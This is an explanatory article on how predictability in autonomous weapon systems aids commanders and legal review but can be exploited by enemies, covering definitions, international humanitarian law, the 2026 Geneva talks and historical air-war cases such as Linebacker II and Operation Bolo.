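# Predictability of autonomous system behavior as an exploitable weakness

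## What does it mean for an autonomous system to be predictable?

The predictability of an autonomous system is the degree to which someone can tell in advance what the system will do or what results its use will have. Armed forces want their systems to be highly predictable, partly for legal reasons, but predictability can also help an enemy. For example, a patrol drone might guard a supply depot by flying the same loop around the fence all night at constant speed, passing the north corner every twelve minutes. Its commander knows where it is at any moment, is sure that it won't wander over the village across the road, and can tell from a single missed pass that something has broken. An intruder who times the drone for two nights learns the same schedule, and knows that after it passes the north corner, there are nearly twelve minutes to cut the fence there before it returns.

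Lawyers, weapons testers and AI researchers use the word "predictability" differently. Some of their disputes are about terminology rather than machines, so this section defines the terms first.

### Autonomous systems and their policies

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes an autonomous system as a closed loop. Sensors take in information from the surroundings, control software processes it, and the machine acts on the result without further human intervention. An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets in this way. Wood's *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) points out that the United States Department of Defense uses much the same definition. It covers weapons that have been in service for decades, such as missiles that home in on radar emissions.

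A system can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a digest of work by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes autonomy, a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, from intelligence, its ability to determine the best way to achieve them. The ICRC cites a count of 49 existing weapon systems that meet its definition and says that such weapons generally run on simple, rule-based software.

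A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. A *deterministic policy* always gives the same action for the same observations, while a *stochastic policy* assigns a probability to each available action and draws one at random. If π(a | o) is the probability of action a after observation o, the policy is deterministic when, for every o, one action has probability 1. The depot drone has a deterministic policy because its position on the loop determines its next move. If it instead continued with probability 0.7 and turned back with probability 0.3 at each corner, its policy would be stochastic.

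### Reliability, understandability and explainability

Reliability is how consistently a system works as intended, without malfunctions, and engineers have long used it to judge weapons. In a statement to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, argued that a separate notion of predictability became necessary only because reliability standards no longer suffice for increasingly autonomous machines. The ICRC illustrates the difference with an anti-personnel landmine, a very simple device whose mechanism is well understood. The mine may be highly reliable, going off every time something above a certain weight presses on it, but the soldier who lays it cannot predict who will step on it or when.

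An unreliable system can also be predictable, because people can often foresee its failures. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, separate predictability from reliability on this ground. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues imagine six self-driving cars that all perform equally well on average, at 62.5 percent. One car has trouble on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can use a map and a weather forecast to decide when not to ride. Two more fail in a pattern that no simple rule about bends and fog can capture. A sensible passenger would choose the car that has trouble in fog and check the forecast, even though its average performance is no better.

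Wallach's own definition is stricter. It counts a weapon as predictable only if the anticipated behavior occurs and yields the intended result. By that standard, a gun that always missed to the left would be unpredictable, which is odd. Zhou and colleagues leave success out of their definition, so a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Their definition is more useful here because an enemy can benefit from knowing that a gun always misses to the left.

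Understandability is how well people grasp why a system acts as it does. Arthur Holland Michel examined how it relates to predictability in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, which UNIDIR published in September 2020. According to UNIDIR's announcement, *Mystery Machines* (2020), the study was prompted by debates about military AI that centered on these two terms while their meaning remained ambiguous. Holland Michel treats them as separate properties and considers both before, during and after a system's use. Before an attack, somebody has to anticipate what the system will do. Afterwards, as Spazian and colleagues summarize the study, investigators need to understand why it behaved as it did and consider whether the people responsible had reasonably anticipated the effects.

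The "black box" of the title is a system whose inputs and outputs are known but whose internal process is hidden. Such a system is hard to understand almost by definition, but it may still be fairly easy to predict for anyone with enough experience of which outputs follow which inputs.

Explainability is narrower still. A system is explainable if its developers can give people a usable account of how it reached a particular output. For deep neural networks, the layered statistical models behind much of modern AI, that account is usually an approximation. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) describes one common method, in which researchers fit a small decision tree to the large model's predictions and then read the tree as an explanation. The tree may not match what happened inside the large model.

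Wood argues that explanations of an autonomous system's behavior matter less to soldiers than many official documents suggest. A soldier needs to know when an autonomous munition will work and when it will not, and training can teach that without teaching the soldier to repair it. Wood compares such systems to animals in combat roles, whose handlers can rely on them without a full explanation of their behavior. On this view, explanations mainly serve the engineers who design a system and find its faults. Zhou and colleagues add that an explanation comes after the event, while the prediction they are interested in has to come before it. Wood's argument is strongest where the battlefield resembles the training ground. Once conditions change, past behavior becomes a weaker guide, and some idea of why the system acted as it did may be the best clue to what it will do next.

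### Predictable to whom?

Nobody can settle how predictable a drone is by examining the drone alone. Holland Michel's study found that predictability and understandability are neither static nor universally measurable, because they depend on the surroundings and on the capacity of the person who is trying to understand the system. Zhou and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form. Let v be the result that interests the observer, for instance whether a journey ends safely. Let p̂ be a predictor, meaning any method that puts odds on v, and let F_b be the family of predictors available on a budget b, which covers such things as data and computing power. A scoring rule S penalizes the predictor according to how far its odds were from what happened. The unpredictability of the system is then the lowest average penalty that any affordable predictor can achieve:

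Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S(p̂, v) ]

A system's predictability, Q, can change even when the system does not. If a car's behavior depends on both bends and fog, an observer who can use only one fact about each journey will predict it badly, and will do better with a second. An earlier version of the paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), points out that some phenomena look unpredictable until a new method or more effort reveals a pattern. The predictability of a military system therefore depends partly on how long an enemy is willing to study it.

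In a variation on the depot example, the drone carries recognition software and will leave its loop to follow a person. Three people want to predict what it will do.

- The legal reviewer has the code, a description of the training data and a file of test results, but has never seen this depot and does not know tonight's weather.
- The commander knows the ground and the orders, and may have the drone's camera feed on a screen, but has probably not read a line of the code.
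- The intruder has nothing except the drone's past behavior as it looks from the grass. Against that, the intruder can watch for as many nights as it takes, and can choose some of the inputs, by driving a goat along the fence, say, and noting whether the drone turns.

Each of them can foresee things that the others cannot. Marijan calls what a military's own operators know about how a system works "internal transparency" and openness to outsiders "external transparency", and warns that too much openness may show malicious actors how to interfere with the system. It is harder to say whether designers can deliberately keep the commander's knowledge separate from the intruder's. Holland Michel called for standard metrics for grading predictability, and anyone assigning such a grade would have to state who is predicting, from what information and in what surroundings.

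### Outcomes and moves

Observers also differ in what they want to foresee. *Outcome predictability* is how well an observer can foresee the results of using a system, such as what it will and will not attack. A ship's captain has it if they know the ship's defensive gun will fire at incoming missiles and never at fishing boats. *Tactical predictability* is how well an observer can foresee the system's particular moves, such as its route, timing or order of fire. An enemy has it if they know the gun always engages the nearest missile first.

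Many users need to predict only a system's results. Zhou and colleagues observe that passengers in a self-driving car cannot predict every action it will take and don't need to, as long as they can predict that it will arrive safely. Their paper also describes a program whose outcomes are easier to predict than its actions. The program sends each consumer complaint to one of five departments at random, and only one department is correct. An observer who guesses which department it will choose will be right one time in five, while an observer who guesses whether the choice is correct can say "no" every time and be right four times in five. Zhou and colleagues give the program a predictability of 0.20, which fits the guess about the department, but they define predictability in terms of correctness, and by that definition the figure should be 0.80.

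The ICRC makes a different distinction, between predictability in a narrow sense, which is knowing the process by which a system works, and in a broad sense, which is knowing the outcome. A loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, can circle over an area until it detects a certain type of radar signal and then dive on the source. Its user may know this process perfectly and still not know which radar it will hit, where or when, or whether civilians will be nearby. A person can therefore know a system's whole policy but be unable to foresee its actions or their results, because they don't know what input it will receive. In this case the enemy controls the input, so a radar crew that knows the weapon is overhead has a fair idea of what will happen if it switches its set on.

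Given these ambiguities, *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) asks what predictability is supposed to require of a weapon, and argues that focusing on it is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. This objection is fair when the demand is only that weapons be "predictable", but it is weaker when the demand specifies who must be able to foresee what.

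### Why deterministic does not mean predictable

A deterministic policy can still be hard to predict. It always takes the same action for the same observations, but that doesn't reveal which action it will take for a new observation. According to the Modern War Institute (2026), a research center at West Point, machine-learning algorithms identify patterns reliably only in conditions like those of their training, and an algorithm that learned to find faces in profile against a black background can do only that. If the developers of the depot drone trained its recognition software on summer images, the first snowfall may lead it to pursue a snow-covered fence post. The drone would make the same mistake if shown the same images again, but knowing that would not have helped the commander predict the mistake the first time.

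How much such a mistake matters depends on what the software controls. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) contrasts an opaque recognition program that reports to a human, who decides what to do, with the same program inside a weapon that can engage targets without one. In the weapon, a recognition error can become an attack that nobody foresaw and perhaps nobody could have foreseen. UNIDIR (2021) calls such failures "known unknowns" because they are bound to happen eventually, but no one can anticipate what form they will take. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, argue that even a system free of design and development errors may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted, and impossible to foresee at deployment.

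In principle, a good enough predictor could foresee everything a deterministic system does. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* accepts this only if the whole setting, including the weather and people, is deterministic and the observer can find the perfect predictor, which is usually intractable in practice. Other machines in the area make prediction harder because, as Spazian and colleagues warn, hidden interactions between autonomous systems can create unintended feedback loops. Wallach notes that each software fix can also alter a system's behavior in ways that only further testing will reveal. A system that keeps learning in the field changes even without a fix.

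A stochastic policy can have predictable overall results even when its individual moves are uncertain. The drone described earlier carries on with probability 0.7 and doubles back with probability 0.3. At any one corner, the best forecast is a 70 percent chance that it carries on, and an observer who always guesses the likelier move will be wrong about three times in ten. Under the Brier score, a common rule that squares the forecast error, the average penalty is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21, and further study cannot reduce it to zero. Over 1,000 independent draws, the drone will carry on about 700 times, and the count will fall between 670 and 730 in roughly 19 cases out of 20. If every path it can draw stays close to the fence, the commander also knows that it will not fly over the village. An intruder who learns the exact probabilities may still not know which way the drone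 will turn on a given night.

A commander mostly needs to foresee the outcomes of a system's behavior, while an enemy benefits mostly from foreseeing its moves. But the simplest way to make outcomes foreseeable is to fix the moves, test them and leave them unchanged. The depot drone with the single loop never strays over the village because it flies the same path every night, but that fixed path also lets the intruder get through the fence.

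## Why do law and military policy require predictability?

The demand for predictable weapons comes from older rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, because nobody can follow those rules without some idea of what a weapon will do. No treaty in force states the requirement explicitly. A speaker for Utrecht University made this argument to government delegates in Geneva on 2 September 2026. In the automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the speaker calls predictability an "implicit operational necessity", since the duties to take precautions and to weigh civilian harm depend on an attacker being able to foresee an attack's effects.

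### From legal review to attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36, which applies earliest in a weapon's life, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This *legal review* can take place years before anyone fires the weapon, so the reviewer has to predict how it will behave. That is easy for a rifle. But suppose the army wants to arm the depot drone to shoot intruders. The reviewer then has to judge how the drone will respond to a soldier with wire cutters, a soldier trying to surrender and a child who has come to fetch the goat. If nobody can tell, the reviewer cannot make the determination that Article 36 requires.

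Article 51 of Additional Protocol I bans indiscriminate attacks, meaning those likely to strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. Under paragraph 4(c), the ban covers attacks with any weapon or method whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. A contagious germ is the textbook example. An attacker can sometimes limit a weapon's effects without predicting its behavior in detail. For example, a drone with fuel for two minutes cannot reach a village ten minutes away, whatever its software does. But the attacker still has to know the fuel load and the distance, and foresee who might be within range.

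Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must also call off an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Applying this last test, known as proportionality, means comparing two forecasts, which a commander cannot make without some idea of what the weapon will hit.

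None of these articles requires certainty. Artillery shells scatter, and gunners describe the scatter by the radius within which half the shells will land. A commander can use that figure to decide whether a target is too close to a school. The decision is harder when the weapon's odds are unknown, as with a drone whose recognition software is about to be used in snow for the first time.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have not, so its articles do not bind them as treaty law. Customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined, also prohibits indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks. States disagree about whether it requires legal reviews. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. Ukraine's delegate told the Geneva meeting that some states outside the Protocol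 have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

### The American directive

The United States has also written one of the most detailed national rules on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with a new version, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published with annotations (CNAS, 2023). The directive applies from design through use in the field and covers both fully autonomous weapons and guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

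The directive's central testing requirement is that a system must function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. This requires outcome predictability even against an enemy who studies the weapon and changes tactics. The directive's definition of failure includes failures that an enemy causes through jamming, false signals or decoys, so a weapon that works only until an enemy learns to fool it does not meet the standard.

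The depot drone on its fixed loop would easily meet the first half of the rule, but it would fail the second once the testers let their mock intruder watch it for two nights. Being predictable is therefore not enough to satisfy the directive. The directive does not prescribe a remedy, so a designer might build a defense that works even when the enemy knows exactly what it will do, for instance by putting a camera on every fence post, or might make the drone's movements harder to predict.

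Other provisions limit how much a system's behavior may vary. It must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator. If the way it operates changes, including through machine learning, it must be tested again. Most new kinds of autonomous weapon also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, though the directive exempts some categories, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals, but not the legal review.

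### What commanders need

Commanders would want predictable systems even if no law required them, partly because predictability helps them coordinate their forces. If a mortar crew at the depot has to fire over the fence, it needs to know that the drone will not be in the way. The commander can give the crew the drone's timetable, or can set a height limit that keeps the drone below the shells. The timetable works only if the drone is tactically predictable, at least to its own side, whereas the height limit works however the drone moves beneath it.

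The risk of friendly fire is another reason to require predictability. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry listed several causes, including the computer's very broad criteria for recognizing such missiles and a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment. The aircrew could not have known that their flight path would match those criteria. Pilots who know what a defensive system will classify as hostile can avoid resembling it, although an enemy with the same knowledge can do so too.

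Commanders also need reason to trust a system. *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage*, an article from the Australian Army's research center, says a commander will not use an AI-enabled system without confidence that it will help achieve the mission. In Geneva, the delegate from Ukraine, which has years of experience of drone warfare, argued that any responsible user, and anyone responsible in the chain of command, must have an interest in a system's reliability and predictability. The delegate called a draft provision on them "ordinary common sense". A commander's confidence can be misplaced if it rests on the system's performance against opponents who did not adapt.

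### The Geneva talks

Since 2017, a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, its task was to draft "elements of an instrument", meaning parts of a possible agreement, without deciding whether that agreement would be legally binding.

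The 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was provisional, with nothing agreed until everything was. Much of it concerns foresight, although it does not contain the word "predictable". It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. This wording follows Article 51(4)(c) closely but explicitly mentions anticipation. Another provision would require states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, partly by restricting its types of target, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of attacks it can make on its own. Such limits form an *operating envelope*, a boundary that the system must stay within, whatever it does there.

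The rolling text also restricts learning in the field. Under it, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The text does not define "mission parameters". If they are the limits of the envelope, the depot drone could learn to vary its route but could not add cars to its list of targets. If they include the route, varying that would also require human intervention.

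Under the draft provision, a state should also review any change people make that has a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. A retrained recognition program would probably need this review, but a new patrol schedule might not. This affects how quickly an army can respond to an enemy who has learned how a system behaves. Britain wanted to replace "significant" with "material", which its delegate considered more familiar in legal reviews. By September 2026 the United States was refusing to accept the provision as drafted, and Russia wanted to delete it.

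#### The dispute over four words

In the final week of talks, the delegates argued over a provision containing the words "reliable", "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" (paragraph 40(c) on 2 September, renumbered 39(c) the next day). Mexico, Peru and Spain supported the words as necessary for complying with humanitarian law. France, Australia, Singapore, Japan and Britain wanted to put "adequately" or "sufficiently" before "predictable" or before the whole list. Australia argued that a system needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment and keep its effects lawful. Singapore noted that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, had questioned what standard the words would set.

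The revised draft that the chair circulated on 3 September dropped "explainable" and put "adequately" only before "reliable", leaving "predictable" unqualified. According to the next transcript, also titled the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Türkiye objected that an unqualified "predictable" could amount to a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, "human operator or otherwise". Pakistan replied that it was not seeking absolute predictability and would consider a qualifier, but wanted to keep the word. Switzerland asked how a state could comply with humanitarian law, such as when assessing collateral damage, if it could not predict the effects of its own systems. Ireland, Panama, Austria, Belgium and Peru also opposed deleting the concept.

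The United States preferred to delete the provision. Its delegate cited a "fundamental concern" with some of the terminology and complained that this and neighboring paragraphs lacked a clear connection to compliance with humanitarian law, but was willing to keep working on them. Israel supported deletion and objected especially to "traceable". Pakistan could not see how states would ensure accountability without traceability. Britain had pointed out the day before that engineers use the term for the ability to reconstruct an AI system's data and decision logic, not for tracing an attack back to a responsible person. In that sense, "traceable" added little to "explainable", and Britain suggested keeping only "explainable". The chair had instead removed "explainable", which Chile, Austria and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots regretted.

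The American position is harder to understand given the country's own rules. In 2020 the Department of Defense adopted principles for AI that include traceability and reliability, and the 2023 directive applies them to autonomous weapons. The department evidently found these terms usable in its own policy, so the American delegation may have objected mainly to making them an international standard that other states could hold the United States to.

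A qualifier such as "adequately" answers Türkiye's point because it doesn't require anyone to promise perfection, but it leaves open how much predictability is adequate. The Australian and British proposals also indicated that the system must be predictable to the people who exercise judgment over it or decide on its development and use. A standard written that way would not require an army to make its weapons predictable to the enemy.

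Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, raises both problems in a forthcoming article. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the difficulties with using predictability as a legal standard include the open-endedness of the term and the military value of unpredictability. Liivoja concludes that any future agreement should spell out what predictability requires rather than leave the term undefined.

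#### What survived

The group officially adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with references to design and development and to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. A few days later, Austria similarly complained of deleted paragraphs and fundamental last-minute changes at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

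The report kept part of the idea of predictability without using the word. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told the same meeting that the adopted measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a system's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The report also affirms the need for human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The chair mentioned prohibitions without listing them, and Human Rights Watch does not say whether the ban on weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" kept its December wording.

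The speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, where Liivoja works, had foreseen roughly this result. The speaker advised delegates to spread the substance of the disputed words across the text, so that it would remain even if they could not agree on the words.

The adopted definition may make a reviewer's forecast harder. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that in a network of sensors and weapons, the component that finds a target and the one that fires at it may change with the circumstances. It may then be impossible to tell in advance which combination makes up the weapon. A reviewer who examines only a missile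 may miss the distant sensor that supplied its target.

The report does not create new legal duties. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that wherever the text uses "must", including in the paragraph on legal reviews, the word reflects only the obligations each state already has. The convention's Review Conference then met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should follow. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding agreement, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that, despite this majority, the delegates could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one.

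### A new ban or the existing law?

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it defines as those whose design or manner of use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. It also proposes a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would rule out the armed depot drone however predictable it was. During the Review Conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

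Russia disagrees. It told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends a related view. It argues that the duty to distinguish between civilians and military targets limits when, where and how armies may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

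The two sides agree about weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Using them is already illegal, and the ICRC's ban would partly restate that. They disagree about weapons that perform well for reasons nobody can explain. For example, a missile guided by a neural network whose workings are obscure might strike only tanks in ten thousand varied trials. Articles 51 and 57 might allow a commander to fire it in conditions like those of the trials. Whether the ICRC's proposal would allow this depends on what counts as a sufficient explanation of the missile's effects, and a strict reading could prohibit a weapon that harms fewer civilians than the alternatives.

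The argument that a new rule would be redundant is weaker. States have often written specific rules for weapons that general law already covered, as in this convention's protocols on mines and incendiary weapons. A specific ban can settle a question before a weapon reaches the battlefield, instead of leaving it to a commander under fire. It would also bind states outside Additional Protocol I if they joined the new treaty, though several have shown little wish to.

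### Effects or individual moves?

The Protocol's rules concern the effects of an attack, above all whom it harms. They do not require an army to reveal its route, timing or order of fire, or even to decide them in advance. Article 37 expressly permits ruses of war, including camouflage, decoys and false information. Article 57 leaves room for surprise because an attacker need not warn civilians in advance when circumstances do not permit it.

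Good average results are not enough, however. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law of war center, argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object under attack, not to a category. Mobile rocket launchers may be lawful targets, but that does not establish that the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van". On this view, a record of 99 correct strikes in 100 does not excuse an army from checking the next target. Someone must be able to foresee what the system will attack in each case, or at least be confident that everything it could attack there is a lawful target.

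Some moves also have legal consequences because they change who gets hurt. For example, a missile may drop debris on a village if it approaches from the east but not from the west. Article 57 also requires an attacker choosing between several targets that offer a similar military advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. A system could lawfully pick among such targets at random only if the danger to civilians was about the same for each.

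The deleted paragraph 39(c) came closest to requiring people to foresee a system's behavior as well as its effects. The University of Nottingham had proposed defining predictability for that paragraph as reliably anticipating a system's "outputs, behavior, and performance" under foreseeable conditions of use. Even that definition would not necessarily have required anyone to foresee every turn the system made. The 2023 directive likewise limits the time and area of an engagement without requiring a fixed path.

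An unarmed depot drone could therefore choose its direction at random at each corner without breaking any of these rules, though the mortar crew would still want to know where it was. Arming it would require checking the possible effects of every path and shot it might choose, including those it would rarely choose.

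## How have enemies exploited predictable defenses and fixed tactics?

An enemy who knows how a force behaves can learn its schedule and plan around it, trigger a predictable response, or make the force keep following a rule until it runs out of a resource it needs. At the depot, the intruder could time the drone's passes, lure it away with a goat, or send one goat after another until its battery drained.

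In most of the well-documented wartime cases, the predictable behavior came from people following orders and habits rather than from software. Each case also has other possible explanations, such as bad equipment, leaks or luck, so none clearly shows how much harm predictability does by itself.

### Learning a schedule

In December 1972, President Nixon sent B-52 heavy bombers against Hanoi in Operation Linebacker II to force North Vietnam back to peace talks. Drenkowski and Grau's *Patterns and Predictability* reconstructs the campaign partly from the report of a Soviet general who was advising the city's air defenses. On the first night, 129 bombers approached from the northwest in a single line, 30 to 60 seconds apart. The raids on the next two nights repeated the times, routes, altitudes and targets, and the fourth night's raid changed little except the route out. The North Vietnamese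 shot down three bombers on the first night, none on the second, six on the third and two on the fourth.

Strategic Air Command, which ran the B-52s from Omaha, had used the same patterns in Vietnam for six years. The North Vietnamese had been studying the bombers for some time. In September 1972, their General Staff sent a team to the south of the country, where B-52s were already bombing, to recommend ways of destroying them. Some procedures gave the raids away. For example, crews tested all their radar jammers at a set point on the way in, which lit up enemy radar screens about half an hour before the bombs fell.

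After releasing its bombs, each aircraft also made a sharp turn that crews had originally learned for escaping a nuclear blast. Drenkowski, who flew B-52s in Vietnam, thinks crews still used it over Hanoi only because nobody dared to change it. The turn pointed the bombers' jamming antennas away from the missile batteries right where the batteries were most concentrated. According to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *B-52s and Linebacker II*, North Vietnamese fighters reported the bombers' altitude to missile crews, who then fired unguided missiles where they expected the bombers to be.

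Some airmen saw the danger of flying common routes before headquarters acted on it. According to HistoryNet, an airman named Strickland, told that the routes made planning easier, retorted that they also made it easier for the enemy to track and shoot down the bombers. After a Christmas pause, headquarters in Omaha handed most of the planning to a headquarters on Guam. On 26 December, 120 bombers attacked Hanoi and two other cities within 15 minutes, using four approach routes, seven attack routes, and varied altitudes and spacing. The North Vietnamese shot down two bombers that night, two the next and none after that.

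By official American figures, the Air Force lost 11 of the 324 bombers it sent on the first four nights, or 3.4 percent. Over the three nights from 26 December, it lost 4 of 240, or 1.7 percent. Teixeira, an Air Force officer and former B-52 navigator, blames the early losses on tight central control and credits the improvement to letting others plan the tactics.

Besides changing the routes, the planners replaced the sharp turn with a shallow one, packed the raid into a much shorter time and, from 27 December, bombed missile sites. The museum adds that the early raids relied on chaff, strips of material that confuse radar, which the wind had blown away. The two sides also disagree about whether losses fell. According to the Soviet report, the missile crews shot down six bombers on 26 December, not two, and improved throughout, firing more than 19 missiles for each bomber shot down in the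 first two days and 6.6 afterwards. Drenkowski and Grau warn that the general relied on North Vietnamese sources, who had reason to exaggerate, but they distrust the American count too. Estimates of the total lost range from the Air Force's 15 to North Vietnam's 34, and Drenkowski and Grau estimate between 22 and 27.

Leaks may also have helped the defenders. On 15 December, the day the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Omaha a list of targets, North Vietnam canceled an order to move missile units away from Hanoi. The repeated routes surely made the defenders' work easier, but the second night's raid used the same routes and lost no bombers, so it is hard to say how many losses the repetition caused.

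The evidence of exploitation is thinner for the American F-117 that Serbian forces shot down on 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air war over Kosovo. It was the first stealth aircraft, built to be hard to see on radar, to be shot down in combat. Lambeth (2002), in *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge*, reports that F-117s from Aviano in Italy had flown roughly the same transit routes four nights in a row. They had little choice, because NATO's commander had banned flights over Bosnia to protect the peace agreement there. Spotters in Italy probably reported the takeoff. Knowing the direction of approach, the Serbs could briefly detect the aircraft with low-frequency radars, which have some chance of picking up an F-117 from the side or below.

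Lambeth lists several other errors that night. American aircraft had earlier bombed the wrong points at three radar sites and left the radars working. Fighters that might have deterred the missile battery from switching on its radar had already left, and the nearest jamming aircraft was 80 to 100 miles away and badly aligned. According to press reports, the Air Force's inquiry attributed the loss to a lucky combination of simple tactics, fast learning and improvisation. *Manned Aircraft Losses Over the Former Yugoslavia, 1994-1999* (Haulman, 2009) mentions the route only as one of several things that might have made the aircraft more vulnerable, along with its turns and the opening of its bomb bay. The battery's commander, Zoltan Dani, had also modified his 1960s-era missiles. His crew fired two, and one hit the aircraft. A helicopter crew rescued the pilot.

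The loss of the F-117 prompted the Air Force to improve its tactics against air defenses. According to a summary of *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge*, jamming, towed decoys and other countermeasures kept NATO from losing more than two aircraft to missiles during the campaign. Neither the summary nor Haulman shows that varying the route would have saved the F-117.

In both campaigns, knowing the route partly made up for poor equipment. A battery that knows where and when to look can use an old radar and turn it on for only a few seconds, or even fire without it. Predictability may therefore matter most to the side with better machines, since its opponent has few other ways to find them.

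### Triggering a known response

Operation Bolo, on 2 January 1967, grew out of the Americans' own predictability. According to Kunsan Air Base's *OPERATION BOLO*, Colonel Robin Olds realized that American formations over North Vietnam kept flying the same approaches. Signals analysts in Hanoi had become expert at using radio frequencies and call signs to tell the F-105, a fighter-bomber that was vulnerable when loaded, from the more dangerous F-4. North Vietnam's MiG fighters concentrated on bomb-laden F-105s, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Operation BOLO*. American rules forbade bombing the MiGs' airfields, so the Americans could destroy the MiGs only by drawing them into the air.

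Olds sent up F-4s disguised as F-105s. According to Air Education and Training Command, the F-4s copied the F-105s' call signs, routes, altitudes, speeds, formations and slang, and carried a jamming pod whose signal the North Vietnamese had come to associate with F-105s. The MiG pilots took off expecting to intercept bombers but met fighters instead. The Americans destroyed half of North Vietnam's MiG-21 force and lost no aircraft. North Vietnam then rarely flew its remaining MiG-21s for some months while it worked out new tactics.

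The disguise drew up the MiGs, which had been avoiding ordinary fights. The F-4s each carried eight air-to-air missiles and no bombs, so they might have won an ordinary fight too. Kadena Air Base adds that the planners timed the operation to follow the Christmas and New Year pause, after which MiGs had been especially active in the past. It also cites General Momyer, the senior American air commander, who reflected that the battle was small by the standards of the Korean War.

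The North Vietnamese had learned to recognize F-105s correctly, but they made the mistake of responding to signs that an enemy could copy. Their policy was reasonable as long as only F-105s used F-105 call signs, but one afternoon Olds had his F-4s use them.

Israel used a similar method on a larger scale on 9 June 1982, against Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. *The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988), a staff-college study based on open sources, identifies two Syrian habits. The batteries were mobile but had stayed dug in for over a year, and their crews often switched on their radars, using more radars than they needed for practice. Small Israeli drones with cameras and radio receivers recorded each battery's location and frequencies.

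The attack opened with decoy drones that looked like attacking aircraft on radar. The drones came out of the afternoon sun, which made it harder for the Syrians to aim by eye and forced them to use radar. The Syrians fired most of their available missiles at the decoys. Once the batteries were reloading with their radars on, the Israelis jammed and shelled them, launched missiles that home in on radar signals, and then bombed what was left.

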